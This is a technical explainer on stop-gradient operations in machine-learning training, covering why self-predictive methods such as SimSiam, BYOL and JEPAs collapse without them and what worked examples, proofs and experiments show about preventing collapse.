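# Stop-gradient operations in predictive training, and how models exploit their absence

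## What a stop-gradient does and when a prediction target needs one

A stop-gradient passes a value forward unchanged but treats it as a constant when machine-learning software calculates how to adjust a model. Programmers use it mainly where a model learns to match a target that it helped to produce, such as its own later estimate of a quantity or its own encoding of the next frame of a video. The training error can then shrink because the prediction improves or because the target shifts toward the prediction. A stop-gradient removes the training signal that would shift the target. *How I learned to stop worrying and love StopGrads* (Shen, Goldstein and colleagues, 2026) lists reinforcement learning, self-distillation (training a model on its own outputs), representation learning and fast image generators among the uses of stop-gradients. Saying that a model "exploits" a missing stop-gradient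 does not imply intent, only that training has found an easier way to reach a low error.

### Loss, gradient and backpropagation

A neural network computes an output from an input and a large set of adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights and written θ. Training needs a loss, a single number that measures how far the output is from what it should be. The gradient of the loss, written ∇, gives the rate at which the loss changes as each parameter increases. Gradient descent moves every parameter a small step in the direction that lowers the loss, then repeats with new examples.

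Backpropagation computes the gradient. In the forward pass, PyTorch, a widely used library for training neural networks, calculates the output and records each operation in a graph. In the backward pass, it goes through the graph in reverse, using the chain rule of calculus to multiply the slopes of successive operations until it reaches the parameters.

A stop-gradient, written sg(·), affects only the backward pass. The JAX documentation illustrates this with the square of x at x = 3, where the result is 9 and the slope is 6. With a stop-gradient around x, the result is still 9 but the slope is 0. PyTorch's name for the operation is "detach". The TensorFlow reference page for *tf.stop_gradient* recommends it where a programmer needs to "pretend that the value was a constant".

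No ordinary function behaves like a stop-gradient, written sg, which returns its input unchanged but is treated as having zero slope. The function that returns its input unchanged has a slope of one, and only a constant function has zero slope everywhere. Treutlein and Hudson, in *Stop-gradients lead to fixed point predictions*, therefore call the operator a notational convention, and *Differentiable Particle Filtering without Modifying the Forward Pass* (2021) treats formulas that contain it as descriptions of programs. For example, the expression x − sg(x) equals zero for every x, but the software assigns it a slope of one. Programmers use this mismatch to give a slope to operations that have no useful one, such as rounding.

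*DiCE* (Foerster, Farquhar and colleagues, 2018) distinguishes two kinds of equality. One expression "evaluates to" another if their forward values agree, and equals it only if all their gradients agree too. The distinction matters in practice. In a one-parameter toy problem, an older method that treats sampled costs as constants gives the correct first derivative, 1 − 4θ, but a second derivative of −2 instead of −4.

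Shen and colleagues define the stop-gradient precisely using two copies of the parameters θ. One copy replaces θ outside the stop-gradient, and the other replaces it inside. The software computes the loss with both copies set to the same value, but to compute the update it differentiates only with respect to the outside copy. The result is a semi-gradient, a term from reinforcement learning for a gradient that accounts for only some of the places where the model appears in the loss.

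A semi-gradient need not be the gradient of any function. *Smooth markets* (2020) gives the example w₁·sg(w₂) − (ε/2)(w₁² + w₂²), for which the software returns the slopes w₂ − εw₁ and −εw₂. If these formed the gradient of a smooth function, the w₁ slope would change with w₂ at the same rate as the w₂ slope changes with w₁, but the rates are 1 and 0. Training with a stop-gradient therefore does not always descend a function, and Shen and colleagues warn that updates may cycle without progress.

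### The two parts of the gradient

Let p be the prediction and t the target, the value that the prediction should match. The correction is t − p, the change that the training step is meant to teach. For the loss L = ½(p − t)², the chain rule gives the full gradient:

∇L = (p − t)(∇p − ∇t) = (p − t)∇p − (p − t)∇t

Gradient descent subtracts a small multiple η of this gradient from the parameters. On its own, the term with ∇p changes the prediction by about η(t − p)‖∇p‖², which moves it toward the target. The term with ∇t, on its own, changes the target by about η(p − t)‖∇t‖², which moves it toward the prediction. Replacing t with sg(t) sets ∇t to zero, leaving only (p − t)∇p. The loss at that step has the same value either way, so you can't tell from it whether the stop-gradient is there.

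JAX's *Higher-order derivatives*, a guide for users of the library, works through a case with numbers. A model estimates the value of a state, meaning the total reward to expect from there on. Three numbers describe each state, and the model multiplies them by three parameters, (0.1, −0.1, 0), and adds up the results. An agent moves from state (1, 2, −1) to state (2, 1, 0) and receives a reward of 1. The prediction is the value of the earlier state, −0.1. The target is the reward plus the model's own value for the later state, 1 + 0.1 = 1.1, so the correction is 1.2. With a stop-gradient on the target, the parameter update is (1.2, 2.4, −1.2). With the full gradient it is (−1.2, 1.2, −1.2), and the first parameter moves in the opposite direction. Applying one tenth of each update gives these results:

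| | Prediction | Target | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the step | −0.10 | 1.10 | 1.20 |
| After a step with the stop-gradient | 0.62 | 1.58 | 0.96 |
| After a step with the full gradient | 0.14 | 0.98 | 0.84 |

The full gradient leaves a smaller gap, and so a lower loss, but it raised the prediction by only 0.24 and achieved the rest of the reduction by lowering the target. The model's value for the later state fell from 0.10 to −0.02, although the agent had observed nothing bad about that state. With the stop-gradient, the prediction rose by 0.72. The target rose too, because the same three parameters produce both numbers. A stop-gradient keeps the loss from pulling the target toward the prediction, but the target can still move when the parameters change. *SCALE* (2026) describes the same pattern in image generation, where each step is a regression toward a frozen reference, and the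 reference changes between steps.

Many of these models predict vectors. *Dual Perspectives on Non-Contrastive Self-Supervised Learning* (Ponce, Terver et al., 2025) describes the standard setup. An encoder f turns an input into a vector, called its representation, and a predictor g uses one representation to predict another. Given two views x and y of the same item, such as two crops of one photograph, the loss compares the prediction g(f(x)) with the target f(y). Gradients through the prediction train both the predictor and the encoder, the latter through x. Gradients through the target also train the encoder, through y, which can lead to collapse, where the encoder gives every input the same representation and the loss is zero.

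A programmer can also build a target directly from a correction. *When Anchors Shift the Target* (2026), on reinforcement learning for diffusion models (generators that turn noise into images step by step), sets the target to sg(p + c), where p is the prediction and c is the desired correction. The difference between prediction and target is then −c, and the gradient is −c∇p, so the training step pushes the prediction in the direction of c. Without the stop-gradient, p cancels out of the difference, leaving a loss of ½c² that training can lower only by shrinking the correction.

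The target term can be useful, and some designers keep it at a weight they choose. *Neural Discrete Representation Learning* (van den Oord, Vinyals and Kavukcuoglu, 2017) replaces each encoder output with the nearest entry in a learned table of vectors. The loss includes the squared distance between output and entry twice. The first copy has a stop-gradient on the output, so it moves the entry toward the output. The second has a stop-gradient on the entry, so it moves the output toward the entry, and its weight is 0.25. Results did not vary for weights between 0.1 and 2.0. DreamerV3, the agent introduced in *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023), has a similar pair of losses. One trains a predictor to match the next representation, and the other makes representations easier to predict. Their weights are 1 and 0.1, according to *VIGOR* (2026). An ordinary squared error would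 weight the two effects equally, and stop-gradients let designers weight them separately.

### Three kinds of target

Whether a target needs a stop-gradient depends on ∇t, the target's gradient with respect to the parameters. What matters is whether the parameters affect the target and whether automatic differentiation tracks that effect.

A prediction target taken from fixed data doesn't need a stop-gradient. When a language model learns to predict the next word of a newspaper article printed last year, its predictions can't change the article, so ∇t is already zero and sg(t) has no effect. The same is true of all next-token prediction on existing text, which is the first and largest stage of training for most language models (a token is a word or a piece of one). Treutlein and Hudson add that a model trained on historical data gains nothing from learning to steer outcomes, because it cannot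 influence its training examples.

A stop-gradient matters most when the model computes its own targets. For example, a navigation app might show an arrival time at the start of a trip and a revised time halfway. A developer might train the app to make its first estimate match the revised one, which draws on more information. Training could make the two agree by making the first estimate more accurate, or by making the app ignore traffic and show the same time throughout. A stop-gradient on the revised estimate removes the pressure to ignore traffic.

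Language models now also learn from such self-generated targets. *Multi-Token Prediction Done Right* (2026) uses self-distillation, with a stop-gradient on the teacher's probabilities. The loss is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution differs from another. It equals the cross-entropy, the usual loss for next-token prediction, plus a term that depends only on the teacher. Because the stop-gradient treats the teacher as a constant, that term adds nothing to the gradient, which is proportional to the model's probabilities minus the teacher's. Training on existing text gives a gradient of the same form, with the actual next token in place of the teacher. The stop-gradient therefore makes a self-generated target act like fixed data during each training step.

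Many targets combine observed data with the model's own output. In the JAX example, the reward was observed and only the value of the later state came from the model, so a stop-gradient around the whole target affects only that value.

The remaining group consists of outcomes in the world that react to the prediction. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a bank that predicts that a loan applicant may default and therefore charges a high interest rate, which makes default more likely. The prediction changes the target through the applicant's finances, not through the software's computation graph, so backpropagation cannot trace the effect. Ordinary training on the observed outcomes therefore behaves as if a stop-gradient were already there. Methods that learn by trial and error which predictions score well can still learn from this effect.

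### What a stop-gradient is not

Freezing weights stops them from changing. In PyTorch, a programmer does this by switching off gradients for the parameters themselves, as PyTorch's *Autograd mechanics* explains. A stop-gradient blocks one path through the graph, but the same weights can still be updated through every other path. *Latent JEPA* (2026), which trains a model to reason about chemistry by predicting representations, contrasts a target encoder that shares weights with the rest of the model, and so still changes during training, with a frozen encoder, which provides a fixed representation space. Freezing is the stronger guarantee against a moving target, but it also prevents the target from improving.

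A stop-gradient leaves the target's value unchanged, but computing the target with a delayed copy of the network changes it. The usual version, the moving-average target, computes t with a second set of weights ξ. After each training step, ξ becomes αξ + (1 − α)θ, so the copy lags behind the current weights θ. BYOL, a 2020 method for learning from unlabelled images, uses an α between 0.996 and 1. At 0.996, the copy closes 0.4% of the distance to the current weights at each step. No gradient flows through the copy, so the method blocks the target term of the gradient as well as making the target change more slowly. Ponce and colleagues point out that if α = 0 and both sets of weights start out equal, the procedure becomes a plain stop-gradient. They also prove that, in general, neither procedure minimizes the loss it was derived from.

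A stop-gradient leaves a value available in the forward pass, so it doesn't hide information the way masking part of an image or withholding the answer to a question does. *Loopholing All the Way* (2026) describes a language model that runs several passes over a text and feeds an internal state from each pass into the next, with a stop-gradient on that state. The stop-gradient only keeps the later pass's loss from training the earlier pass to produce more helpful states. The later pass still receives the full state and can use anything in it, including the answer if it happens to be there. *Latent JEPA* therefore both puts a stop-gradient on the target and withholds from the predicting side some information that the target's encoder receives.

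## How an encoder collapses when its target is trainable

Some models learn by predicting the encoding of one crop of a photograph from another crop. Their designers want the encoder to keep what the crops share, such as the dog in the picture, and drop what differs, such as the position of the crop. But the loss measures only how well the prediction matches the target, so a collapsed encoder can score perfectly even though its output carries no information about the photograph.

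Ponce and colleagues describe two forms of this solution. The encoder can output any constant while the predictor returns its input unchanged, or the encoder can output zero while the predictor maps zero to zero. Both give a prediction error of zero, so no useful encoder can score better. A stop-gradient doesn't rule them out, because it changes only the gradient and not the loss. In *Conditional Predictive Sufficient Statistics for Visual Representation Learning*, Hong (2026) proves that a constant encoding reaches the lowest possible loss with or without a stop-gradient in a model that predicts the encoding of the next image patch. Whether an encoder collapses therefore depends on the path training takes from the starting weights.

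### A model with one number

The smallest model that shows the effect has one weight in the encoder and one in the predictor. Let each view be a single number with mean zero and variance one, and let ρ be the correlation between the views x and y. The encoder multiplies its input by w, and the predictor multiplies the result by a. The prediction is then awx and the target is wy. Because x² and y² average one and xy averages ρ, the average loss is

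L = ½E[(awx − wy)²] = ½w²(a² − 2aρ + 1)

where E stands for the average over the data. The full gradient with respect to w is

∂L/∂w = w(a² − 2aρ + 1)

The bracket equals (a − ρ)² + (1 − ρ²). The square can't be negative, and 1 − ρ² is positive for any positive correlation below 1, so the bracket is always positive. The gradient then has the same sign as w, so gradient descent moves w toward zero for every value of a.

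With ρ = 0.8, a = 0.5 and w = 1, the bracket and the gradient both equal 0.25 − 0.8 + 1 = 0.45. One step of size 0.1 lowers w from 1 to 0.955. If a stays at 0.5, w is about 0.10 after 50 steps and the loss has fallen by 99%. The predictions are no better, because the error and the target have shrunk by the same factor.

A better predictor slows the shrinkage but can't stop it. The best value of a is ρ, which in this example reduces the bracket from 0.45 to 0.36. The remaining 1 − ρ² is the share of the variation in y that x doesn't explain. No predictor of this kind can remove the error this causes, but shrinking w reduces it. The collapse is therefore slower when the views are more predictable. At ρ = 0.99, the best predictor leaves a bracket of about 0.02, and w shrinks about 18 times more slowly than at ρ = 0.8.

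### The proof for linear networks

Ponce and colleagues prove that the same thing happens when the encoder and predictor are matrices, A and B. Their loss is ½‖BAx − Ay‖² plus weight decay, a penalty of λ/2 times the sum of the squared weights. They study gradient flow, an idealized gradient descent with infinitely small steps, and calculate how the size of the encoder changes over time:

d/dt (½‖A‖²) = −E‖BAx − Ay‖² − λ‖A‖²

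Neither term on the right can be positive, so ‖A‖² never increases. The weight-decay term makes it shrink to zero at least as fast as e^(−2λt). Under these conditions, a linear encoder always collapses without a stop-gradient or a moving-average target.

The guaranteed speed comes from weight decay, but weight decay alone doesn't cause the collapse. In ordinary training with fixed targets, weight decay doesn't make the weights vanish, because shrinking them too far makes the predictions worse and the loss pushes them back up. With a trainable target, that opposing push is missing, and the prediction error also shrinks the encoder, as the first term of the equation shows. Without weight decay, the equation still guarantees shrinkage for as long as any prediction error remains, but it no longer guarantees a speed.

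Tian, Chen and Ganguli (2021) gave an earlier proof in *Understanding Self-Supervised Learning Dynamics without Contrastive Pairs*, which treats each view as a shared part plus independent noise. A matrix H determines how fast the encoder's weights shrink. If the shared part has variance ρ, the noise has variance 1 − ρ and there is no weight decay, the one-weight version of H is the bracket a² − 2aρ + 1. The proof requires the smallest eigenvalue of H, which sets the slowest rate of shrinkage, to stay above a positive number throughout training. Ponce and colleagues drop this condition because it is hard to guarantee in practice. Dropping it is a smaller improvement than it seems, because weight decay adds a positive amount to every eigenvalue of H and so satisfies the condition automatically. Unlike the earlier proof, Ponce and colleagues' proof also covers pairs of views from different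 distributions, such as a clean image and a blurred one.

Neither proof shows that a deep network must collapse, so the evidence for collapse in deep networks comes from experiments. A linear encoder with no constant term can collapse only by shrinking to zero, whereas a deep network can also collapse by outputting a nonzero constant.

### The SimSiam experiment

Chen and He (2020), in *Exploring Simple Siamese Representation Learning*, tested a full-size image network with and without the stop-gradient, keeping the architecture and every training setting the same. Their method, SimSiam, encodes two randomly altered versions of each photograph with the same network. The loss is minus the cosine of the angle between the predicted vector and the target vector, so it reaches its minimum of −1 when the two point in the same direction. Chen and He trained the network on ImageNet, a collection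 of photographs in 1,000 classes, without the class labels. To find out what the encoder had learned, they froze it and trained a linear classifier on its outputs.

Without the stop-gradient, the loss quickly reached −1 and the classifier's accuracy was 0.1%, the same as guessing at random among 1,000 classes. Accuracy was 67.7% with the stop-gradient. Chen and He also measured the spread of the outputs by scaling each vector to length one and taking the standard deviation of each coordinate across images. The spread fell to zero without the stop-gradient, so every photograph had the same encoding. With it, the spread stayed near 0.022, the value for 2,048-dimensional vectors distributed evenly across all directions.

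The network in this experiment can't lower its loss by shrinking every output, as the one-number model does, because the cosine ignores length. It collapsed anyway, by pointing all its outputs in one direction. Both versions had a predictor and used batch normalization, which rescales values inside the network using the average and spread of the current batch of images. Neither component prevented the collapse.

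Xu, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Next-Embedding Prediction Makes Strong Vision Learners*, obtained the same result with a different design. Their model, a Transformer, reads an image as a sequence of patches and predicts the encoding of each patch from those before it. When they removed the stop-gradient, the loss again went to −1. They took this as a sign that all the encodings had become identical, and recorded the run as a failure. With the stop-gradient, the model reached 76.8% on ImageNet after further training with labels. That figure isn't comparable with SimSiam's 67.7%, because Chen and He kept the encoder frozen while they trained the classifier.

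### Why the loss hides a collapse

In both experiments the collapsed model had the lower loss, so choosing the model with the lowest loss would have selected the useless one. Measuring the loss on new data doesn't help, because the same encoder produces the targets there too. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) gives a mild example from models that learn to predict their own later internal states. Removing the stop-gradient from the target lowered the losses on held-out text by about 0.02 but didn't make the representations any better at prediction. On two puzzle tasks, one about paths through a graph, the models needed the stop-gradient to reach high accuracy.

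Accuracy on a separate task is a better guide, but it doesn't show why a model failed. Chen and He point out that a model whose training diverges can also score at chance. In another of their tests, the predictor kept its random starting weights and accuracy was 1.5%, but the loss stayed high and training never converged. Zero spread in the outputs is direct evidence that they are constant.

A collapse can also have no visible effect on accuracy. Hong trained small next-patch models on MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs in ten classes), and measured both the loss and the effective rank of the patch encodings, which is roughly the number of directions in which they vary. The accuracy in the table is from a linear classifier on the model's best layer.

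| Dataset | Stop-gradient | Loss | Effective rank | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Yes | −0.926 | 17.1 | 87.3% |
| MNIST | No | −1.000 | 4.0 | 60.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | Yes | −0.958 | 21.0 | 32.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | No | −1.000 | 2.1 | 32.7% |

On CIFAR-10 the effective rank fell by nine tenths, but accuracy didn't fall. The accuracy test was unlikely to detect a difference, because even the model with the stop-gradient barely improved on a linear classifier on the raw pixels, which scores 32.1%. Hong ran each version only once, for at most 16 passes through the data, so the exact numbers deserve little weight, but the rank fell sharply on both datasets. Hong recommends recording effective rank alongside the loss and never choosing between models by the loss.

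Effective rank doesn't detect every failure. In another of Hong's tests, the stop-gradient was in place, but the model was trained to match the current patch, which was already in its input, instead of the next one. The model learned to copy, though its encodings still varied. The MNIST loss again reached −1.000 and accuracy was only 50.1%, but the effective rank was 14.6.

Raw spread can also suggest collapse when there is none. *Clin-JEPA* (2026), on models that predict how patients' health records will develop, sets a spread of 0.05 as the threshold for collapse. Two test runs without a warm-up stage fell below it within 800 to 2,250 training steps, but a later check found that only one had collapsed. In the other, the vectors were about 16 times smaller than those of a reference encoder but still varied in nearly as many directions. Scaling the vectors to length one before measuring the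 spread, as Chen and He did, avoids this mistake.

### Slow collapse

SimSiam collapsed almost at once, but in *A Minimal Model of Representation Collapse*, Yao, Li and Liu (2026) found cases where a model improves first and collapses later. They trained networks to place each image close to a vector for its class. Unlike in ordinary classification, the class vectors were also trainable, so images and classes could move toward each other. On both MNIST and CIFAR-10, accuracy on the training images rose quickly and then declined while the loss went on falling. Training accuracy normally keeps rising, even when a model overfits.

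To explain this, Yao and colleagues built a model with no network, where gradient descent moves the image and class vectors directly. If every image belongs clearly to one class, the image vectors gather around their class vector, the classes stay apart, and the loss reaches zero without a collapse.

The outcome changes when a share r of the images can't be classified consistently, perhaps because of wrong labels or because the network can't tell them apart. The model represents these by attaching each one to all the classes at once. Such an image settles at v̄, the average of all the class vectors. Each class vector vᵢ settles at the average of the images attached to it, which gives

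vᵢ = (1 − r)vᵢ + r·v̄

For any r above zero, the only solution is vᵢ = v̄, so all the classes end up at the same point. Images move toward their classes at a rate γ, which depends on the learning rate, but the classes merge at a rate of about γr. If 5% of the images are inconsistent, merging is about 20 times slower than fitting, which explains why accuracy rises before it falls. As in the one-number model, better predictions can't remove all the error, so training removes the rest by drawing the targets together, and this happens more slowly when there is less error left to remove.

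Yao and colleagues then added a predictor that the images and classes share. If the predictor is a single number a, their equations for the full gradient allow separate classes at the end of training only if 4a²(1 − r) = (a² + 1)². That is impossible because 4a² is never larger than (a² + 1)². With a stop-gradient, the condition becomes a² = 1 − r, which a predictor can satisfy as long as the class vectors average to zero.

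Yao and colleagues tested this on MNIST with a small image network and a linear predictor, for 200 passes through the data. Without the stop-gradient, training accuracy rose and then fell, and the distance between the two closest class vectors kept shrinking toward zero. With the stop-gradient, accuracy rose similarly at first but then stayed high, and the closest classes remained a fixed distance apart. The loss in this run levelled off well above the value it reached without the stop-gradient. They ran each version only once, and they warn that random fluctuations could still cause an occasional collapse, especially in long runs. Their analysis also leaves out weight decay and momentum, which most practical training uses.

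The pressure can also arise without inconsistent images. When Yao and colleagues replaced the freely moving image vectors with the outputs of a linear network, the class vectors drew together even at r = 0. The network couldn't place every image exactly on its class vector, and shrinking all the vectors reduced the remaining error. This kind of shrinkage does less harm because it preserves the relative positions of the classes, so it barely affects classification.

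A slow collapse is easy to miss in a short trial. *Clin-JEPA* justifies its short test runs by arguing that collapse sets in within a few hundred steps of unfreezing the encoder. That fits the failures it reports, but a model of the kind Yao and colleagues describe would still be improving at that point.

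## Why blocking one branch prevents collapse, and when it fails

In the one-number model, with encoder weight w, predictor weight a and correlation ρ between the views, the full gradient always shrinks the encoder. With a stop-gradient on the target, the gradient for w becomes

∂L/∂w = w·a(a − ρ)

With the same numbers as before (ρ = 0.8, a = 0.5 and w = 1), this is 0.5 × (0.5 − 0.8) = −0.15, so w grows. The predictor multiplies by 0.5, but 0.8 would minimize the error, so the predictions are too small, and increasing w makes them larger.

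The full gradient was +0.45, so the target branch contributed +0.60. If a programmer puts the stop-gradient on the encoder output that enters the predictor, instead of on the target, only the target branch's +0.60 remains. The encoder then shrinks faster than it does with no stop-gradient. A better predictor doesn't stop the shrinking, because the remaining gradient is still 1 − ρ² = 0.36 at a = ρ.

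### Where training ends

The predictor trains at the same time as the encoder. Its gradient is w²(a − ρ), so gradient descent moves a toward ρ from either side. When a reaches ρ, the predictor's and encoder's gradients are both zero, and w stops changing.

To find the final w, multiply the gradient for w by w and the gradient for a by a. Both products equal w²a(a − ρ), so w² and a² change at the same rate. Their difference, w² − a², therefore keeps its starting value if the training steps are small. From w = 1 and a = 0.5 the difference is 0.75, so when a reaches 0.8, w² is 0.64 + 0.75 = 1.39 and w is about 1.18. Other starting points end differently:

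| Starting w | Starting a | Predictor | w² − a² | Final w | Final a |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | trained | 0.75 | 1.18 | 0.80 |
| 0.2 | 0.5 | trained | −0.21 | 0.66 | 0.80 |
| 0.2 | 1.2 | trained | −1.40 | 0 | 1.18 |
| 1 | 1 | fixed | changes | 0 | 1 |

When the encoder starts at w = 0.2 and the predictor at a = 1.2, the predictions are too large, so training reduces both numbers. Reaching a = 0.8 would require w² = 0.64 − 1.40, which is negative, so the encoder reaches zero first and the predictor stops at 1.18. An encoder that starts just as small but has a predictor of 0.5 grows to 0.66, so a small encoder alone doesn't cause collapse. A predictor that starts below zero is riskier, because w then shrinks until a has crossed zero. The encoder avoids collapse in that case only if w² starts out larger than a².

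Removing the predictor amounts to fixing a at 1. The gradient is then w(1 − ρ), which is positive for any positive w and any correlation below 1, so the encoder always collapses. Without a predictor, the two branches contribute equally to the gradient on w, so the stop-gradient only halves the speed of the collapse. Tian and colleagues prove the same result for linear networks and report that both BYOL and SimSiam collapse without a predictor.

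Training can also fail when the predictor can't learn. If a stays at 0.5, the predictions are always too small and w grows without limit. SimSiam's loss ignores vector length, so this growth can't fully explain why Chen and He's run with a frozen random predictor never converged. But that predictor, like the fixed a, couldn't reach a value at which the encoder could settle.

Successful training can raise the loss. In the run from w = 1 and a = 0.5, the loss rises from 0.225 to 0.250 because the variance of the encoder's output grows by 39%. The predictions still improve, as the mean squared error falls from 45% to 36% of that variance.

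### From one number to many directions

Real encoders output vectors, which can collapse in some directions but not others. Tian and colleagues analyse a linear model whose encoder and predictor are matrices W and P. When both learn at the same speed and there is no weight decay, the matrix WWᵀ − PᵀP stays constant, as w² − a² does. The predictor therefore can't learn to match the target while the encoder learns nothing. This matters because users normally keep only the encoder after training.

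An encoder's outputs usually vary more in some directions than in others. If the predictor stretches or shrinks each of those directions without mixing them, each direction follows its own copy of the one-number model. Tian and colleagues prove that the predictor and encoder line up this way under strong assumptions: the data vary equally in all directions, the predictor is a symmetric matrix, and a further condition on the weights holds throughout training.

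They then trained BYOL on STL-10, a collection of colour photographs, without enforcing these assumptions. The predictor became more symmetric and gradually lined up with the encoder. Some directions of the encoder's output grew while others shrank toward zero, so a stop-gradient and a predictor didn't preserve everything the encoder could represent.

Weight decay makes the outcome depend less on the starting weights. With a decay of strength λ on both weights, w² − a² fades to zero, so the encoder and predictor end up equal in size. The stable nonzero solution of the one-number model is then

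w = a = ½(ρ + √(ρ² − 4λ))

For ρ = 0.8 and λ = 0.1, this is about 0.645. A run that starts with w = a below about 0.155 still collapses. If λ is larger than ρ²/4 = 0.16, no nonzero solution exists and every run collapses.

Weak weight decay can let a run recover from a bad start. At λ = 0.01, in the run that starts from w = 0.2 and a = 1.2, w first falls below 0.0001, but the decay shrinks a too. Some time after a falls below 0.8, w starts to grow again, and both end near 0.79. On STL-10, Tian and colleagues' BYOL runs with a linear predictor reached 74.5% accuracy with weight decay and 70.6% without it.

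When w and a are equal, the encoder grows if w is too small and shrinks if w is too large. Researchers call this implicit variance regularization, because training controls the spread of the outputs even though the loss has no term for it. Without weight decay, the growth rate is w²(ρ − w), so directions with small w grow very slowly at first. The cosine loss also regulates the spread, through different dynamics. Loss functions that make all directions learn at similar speeds accelerate early training and can make a moving-average target unnecessary.

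### How fast the predictor should learn

Suppose that the predictor learns α times as fast as the encoder. The constant quantity becomes w² − a²/α, and the run from w = 0.2 and a = 1.2 avoids collapse if α is larger than 20. At α = 25, w ends at about 0.09. As α increases further, the final w approaches its starting value of 0.2. A faster predictor prevents collapse because it adjusts before the encoder shrinks to zero, but it also leaves the encoder little error to learn from.

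Tang, Guo and colleagues (2023) prove a theorem about this limit in *Understanding Self-Predictive Learning for Reinforcement Learning*. They study an agent that encodes each state of its environment and predicts the encoding of the next one. In their idealized version, the encoder is a table with one vector per state, and the predictor is always the best linear predictor for the current encoder. With a stop-gradient on the target, the lengths of the table's columns and the angles between them never change, so columns that start out different can't become the same.

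In the one-number model, the best predictor has a = ρ, which makes the gradient for w zero, so the encoder can't change. In a larger model, the encoder can still rotate, and it learns about the environment through this rotation.

Tang and colleagues tested both ingredients on 100 randomly generated environments, using encodings with two coordinates. The two columns of the table started at right angles and stayed nearly perpendicular with a stop-gradient and an optimal predictor. They began to line up when the researchers used the full gradient or added random noise to the predictor. The noise test shows that an inaccurate predictor can cause collapse, but it is only indirect evidence about learning speed, because a slow predictor's errors come from lagging behind the encoder and aren't random.

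When Tian and colleagues calculated the best linear predictor at every training step in BYOL, they got 40.7% accuracy on STL-10, against 74% to 75% with a linear predictor trained in the ordinary way. This result is consistent with Tang and colleagues' theorem. An encoder whose covariance never changes can't strengthen directions that start out weak, so preventing collapse this way may also prevent useful growth. Tian and colleagues also had to estimate the best predictor from batches of images, and estimation errors could have done the same damage as the added noise.

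DirectPred, a different rule from Tian and colleagues, worked much better. It measures how strongly the encoder's outputs vary in each direction and sets the predictor's strength there close to the square root of that number. Weight decay would eventually produce the same relation. After 300 passes through ImageNet, DirectPred reached 72.4% accuracy, compared with 69.9% for a trained linear predictor and 72.5% for BYOL's usual two-layer predictor. A predictor in balance with its encoder therefore seems more useful than one that is always optimal.

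### Moving-average targets

BYOL and V-JEPA, which learns from video by predicting the encodings of hidden parts, both use a moving-average target. Such a target already includes a stop-gradient, so the question is what the delay from averaging adds.

In the one-number model, let the delayed copy have weight τw. While the encoder is growing, the copy lags behind and τ is below 1. The gradient for w becomes w·a(a − τρ), so the predictor's target is τρ, which rises to ρ as the copy catches up. Tian and colleagues describe this as an automatic curriculum, which starts the predictor on an easy target and makes it harder. However, the lag slows training, and the low early target can leave more of the weak directions trapped near zero.

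How much the delay helps depends on the predictor. Tian and colleagues trained BYOL on STL-10 with and without it:

| Predictor | Accuracy with moving average | Accuracy without |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 74.5% | 72.9% |
| Linear, forced to be symmetric | 75.1% | 36.6% |
| Two layers | 78.9% | 66.0% |

Tian and colleagues argue that the symmetric predictor fails because, without the delay, its directions can grow before they line up with the encoder's. If so, other ways of meeting this alignment condition should also work. Without a moving average, a faster predictor restored the accuracy, and so did weight decay on the predictor alone, which gave 71.1%.

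BYOL originally needed the moving average, but its developers later found that they could drop it by raising the predictor's learning rate. SimSiam works without one, though it may be more fragile. Li and colleagues found that SimSiam's accuracy on ImageNet depends sharply on network size, while BYOL's does not. The two methods also differ in other ways, so this comparison doesn't prove that the moving average is the cause.

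### Training without an objective

Ordinary gradient descent with small steps keeps lowering its loss, and a loss that can't go below zero must eventually level off. This argument doesn't apply to stop-gradient training, because its updates need not consistently lower any function.

In the one-number model, the slopes for w and a can't form the gradient of a smooth function. If they did, the w slope would change with a at the same rate as the a slope changes with w. The first rate is w(2a − ρ) and the second is 2w(a − ρ). At w = 1, a = 0.5 and ρ = 0.8, they are 0.2 and −0.6.

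Ponce and colleagues prove that, apart from exceptional data distributions, neither stop-gradient nor moving-average training follows the gradient of any smooth function. "Bootstrap Your Own Latent" had conjectured this for its method, BYOL. The proof is for a squared-error loss with weight decay and applies to smooth encoders and predictors whose last layer is linear.

Training can still steadily improve some quantity without such a function. In the one-number model without weight decay, (a − ρ)² never increases during training, although the updates aren't its gradient. Tang and colleagues found a more useful quantity in reinforcement learning, which measures how much an encoding captures of the way states follow one another. Training never lowers it if three conditions hold: the predictor is optimal, the columns start at right angles to each other and with length one, and every move between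 two states is as likely as the reverse move. Without the last condition, the measure sometimes fell. In a deliberately difficult three-state environment, it barely rose above its starting value.

Ponce and colleagues trained a large video model for 300,000 steps using V-JEPA's code, once with a plain stop-gradient and once with a moving-average target. In both runs, the original loss reached its lowest value early and was higher afterwards. The step-to-step changes in the weights never approached zero, so neither run appeared to converge. Accuracy at recognizing actions rose in both, then fell late in the stop-gradient run and levelled off in the moving-average run.

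These runs are weak evidence that the method itself can't converge, because Ponce and colleagues kept the learning rate fixed to simplify the setup. With a fixed rate, the weights also keep changing in ordinary training on random batches, since each batch gives a slightly different gradient. The late fall in accuracy matters more in practice. A stop-gradient model can learn something useful and then lose part of it, so a developer can't assume that longer training is safe.

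Ponce and colleagues also prove that if either procedure converges, the result is in general not a zero-error collapsed solution. This doesn't guarantee that training will converge or show that a collapsed encoder is unstable. A collapsed encoder has no prediction error, so the stop-gradient update changes it only through weight decay. The result also doesn't rule out partial collapse, where an encoder keeps one useful direction but loses all the others.

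Linear networks are an exception to the result, because zero weights are always a possible end point for them. Ponce and colleagues simulated 10,000 random cases with a single input number and an encoder with two outputs. All of them converged, but 18.0% of the stop-gradient runs and 7.2% of the moving-average runs ended at zero. A further theorem shows that the nonzero solutions are, in general, stable, meaning that a run will settle at one if it comes close enough, but it doesn't show that a run will get that close.

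### Predicting collapse from the starting weights

Whether a run gets close to a useful solution depends on where it starts. In *Drive vs. Decay*, De Melo Costa, Ahn and colleagues (2026) calculate which directions of a nearly collapsed encoder will grow. Their theory covers joint-embedding predictive architectures (JEPAs), which hide part of an input and predict the encoding of a target view from the rest.

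They treat the predictor as fixed and follow one direction of the encoder at a time. If w is the encoder's weight in that direction and v is the weight of its moving-average copy, then near zero

dw/dt = γv − σw and dv/dt = β(w − v)

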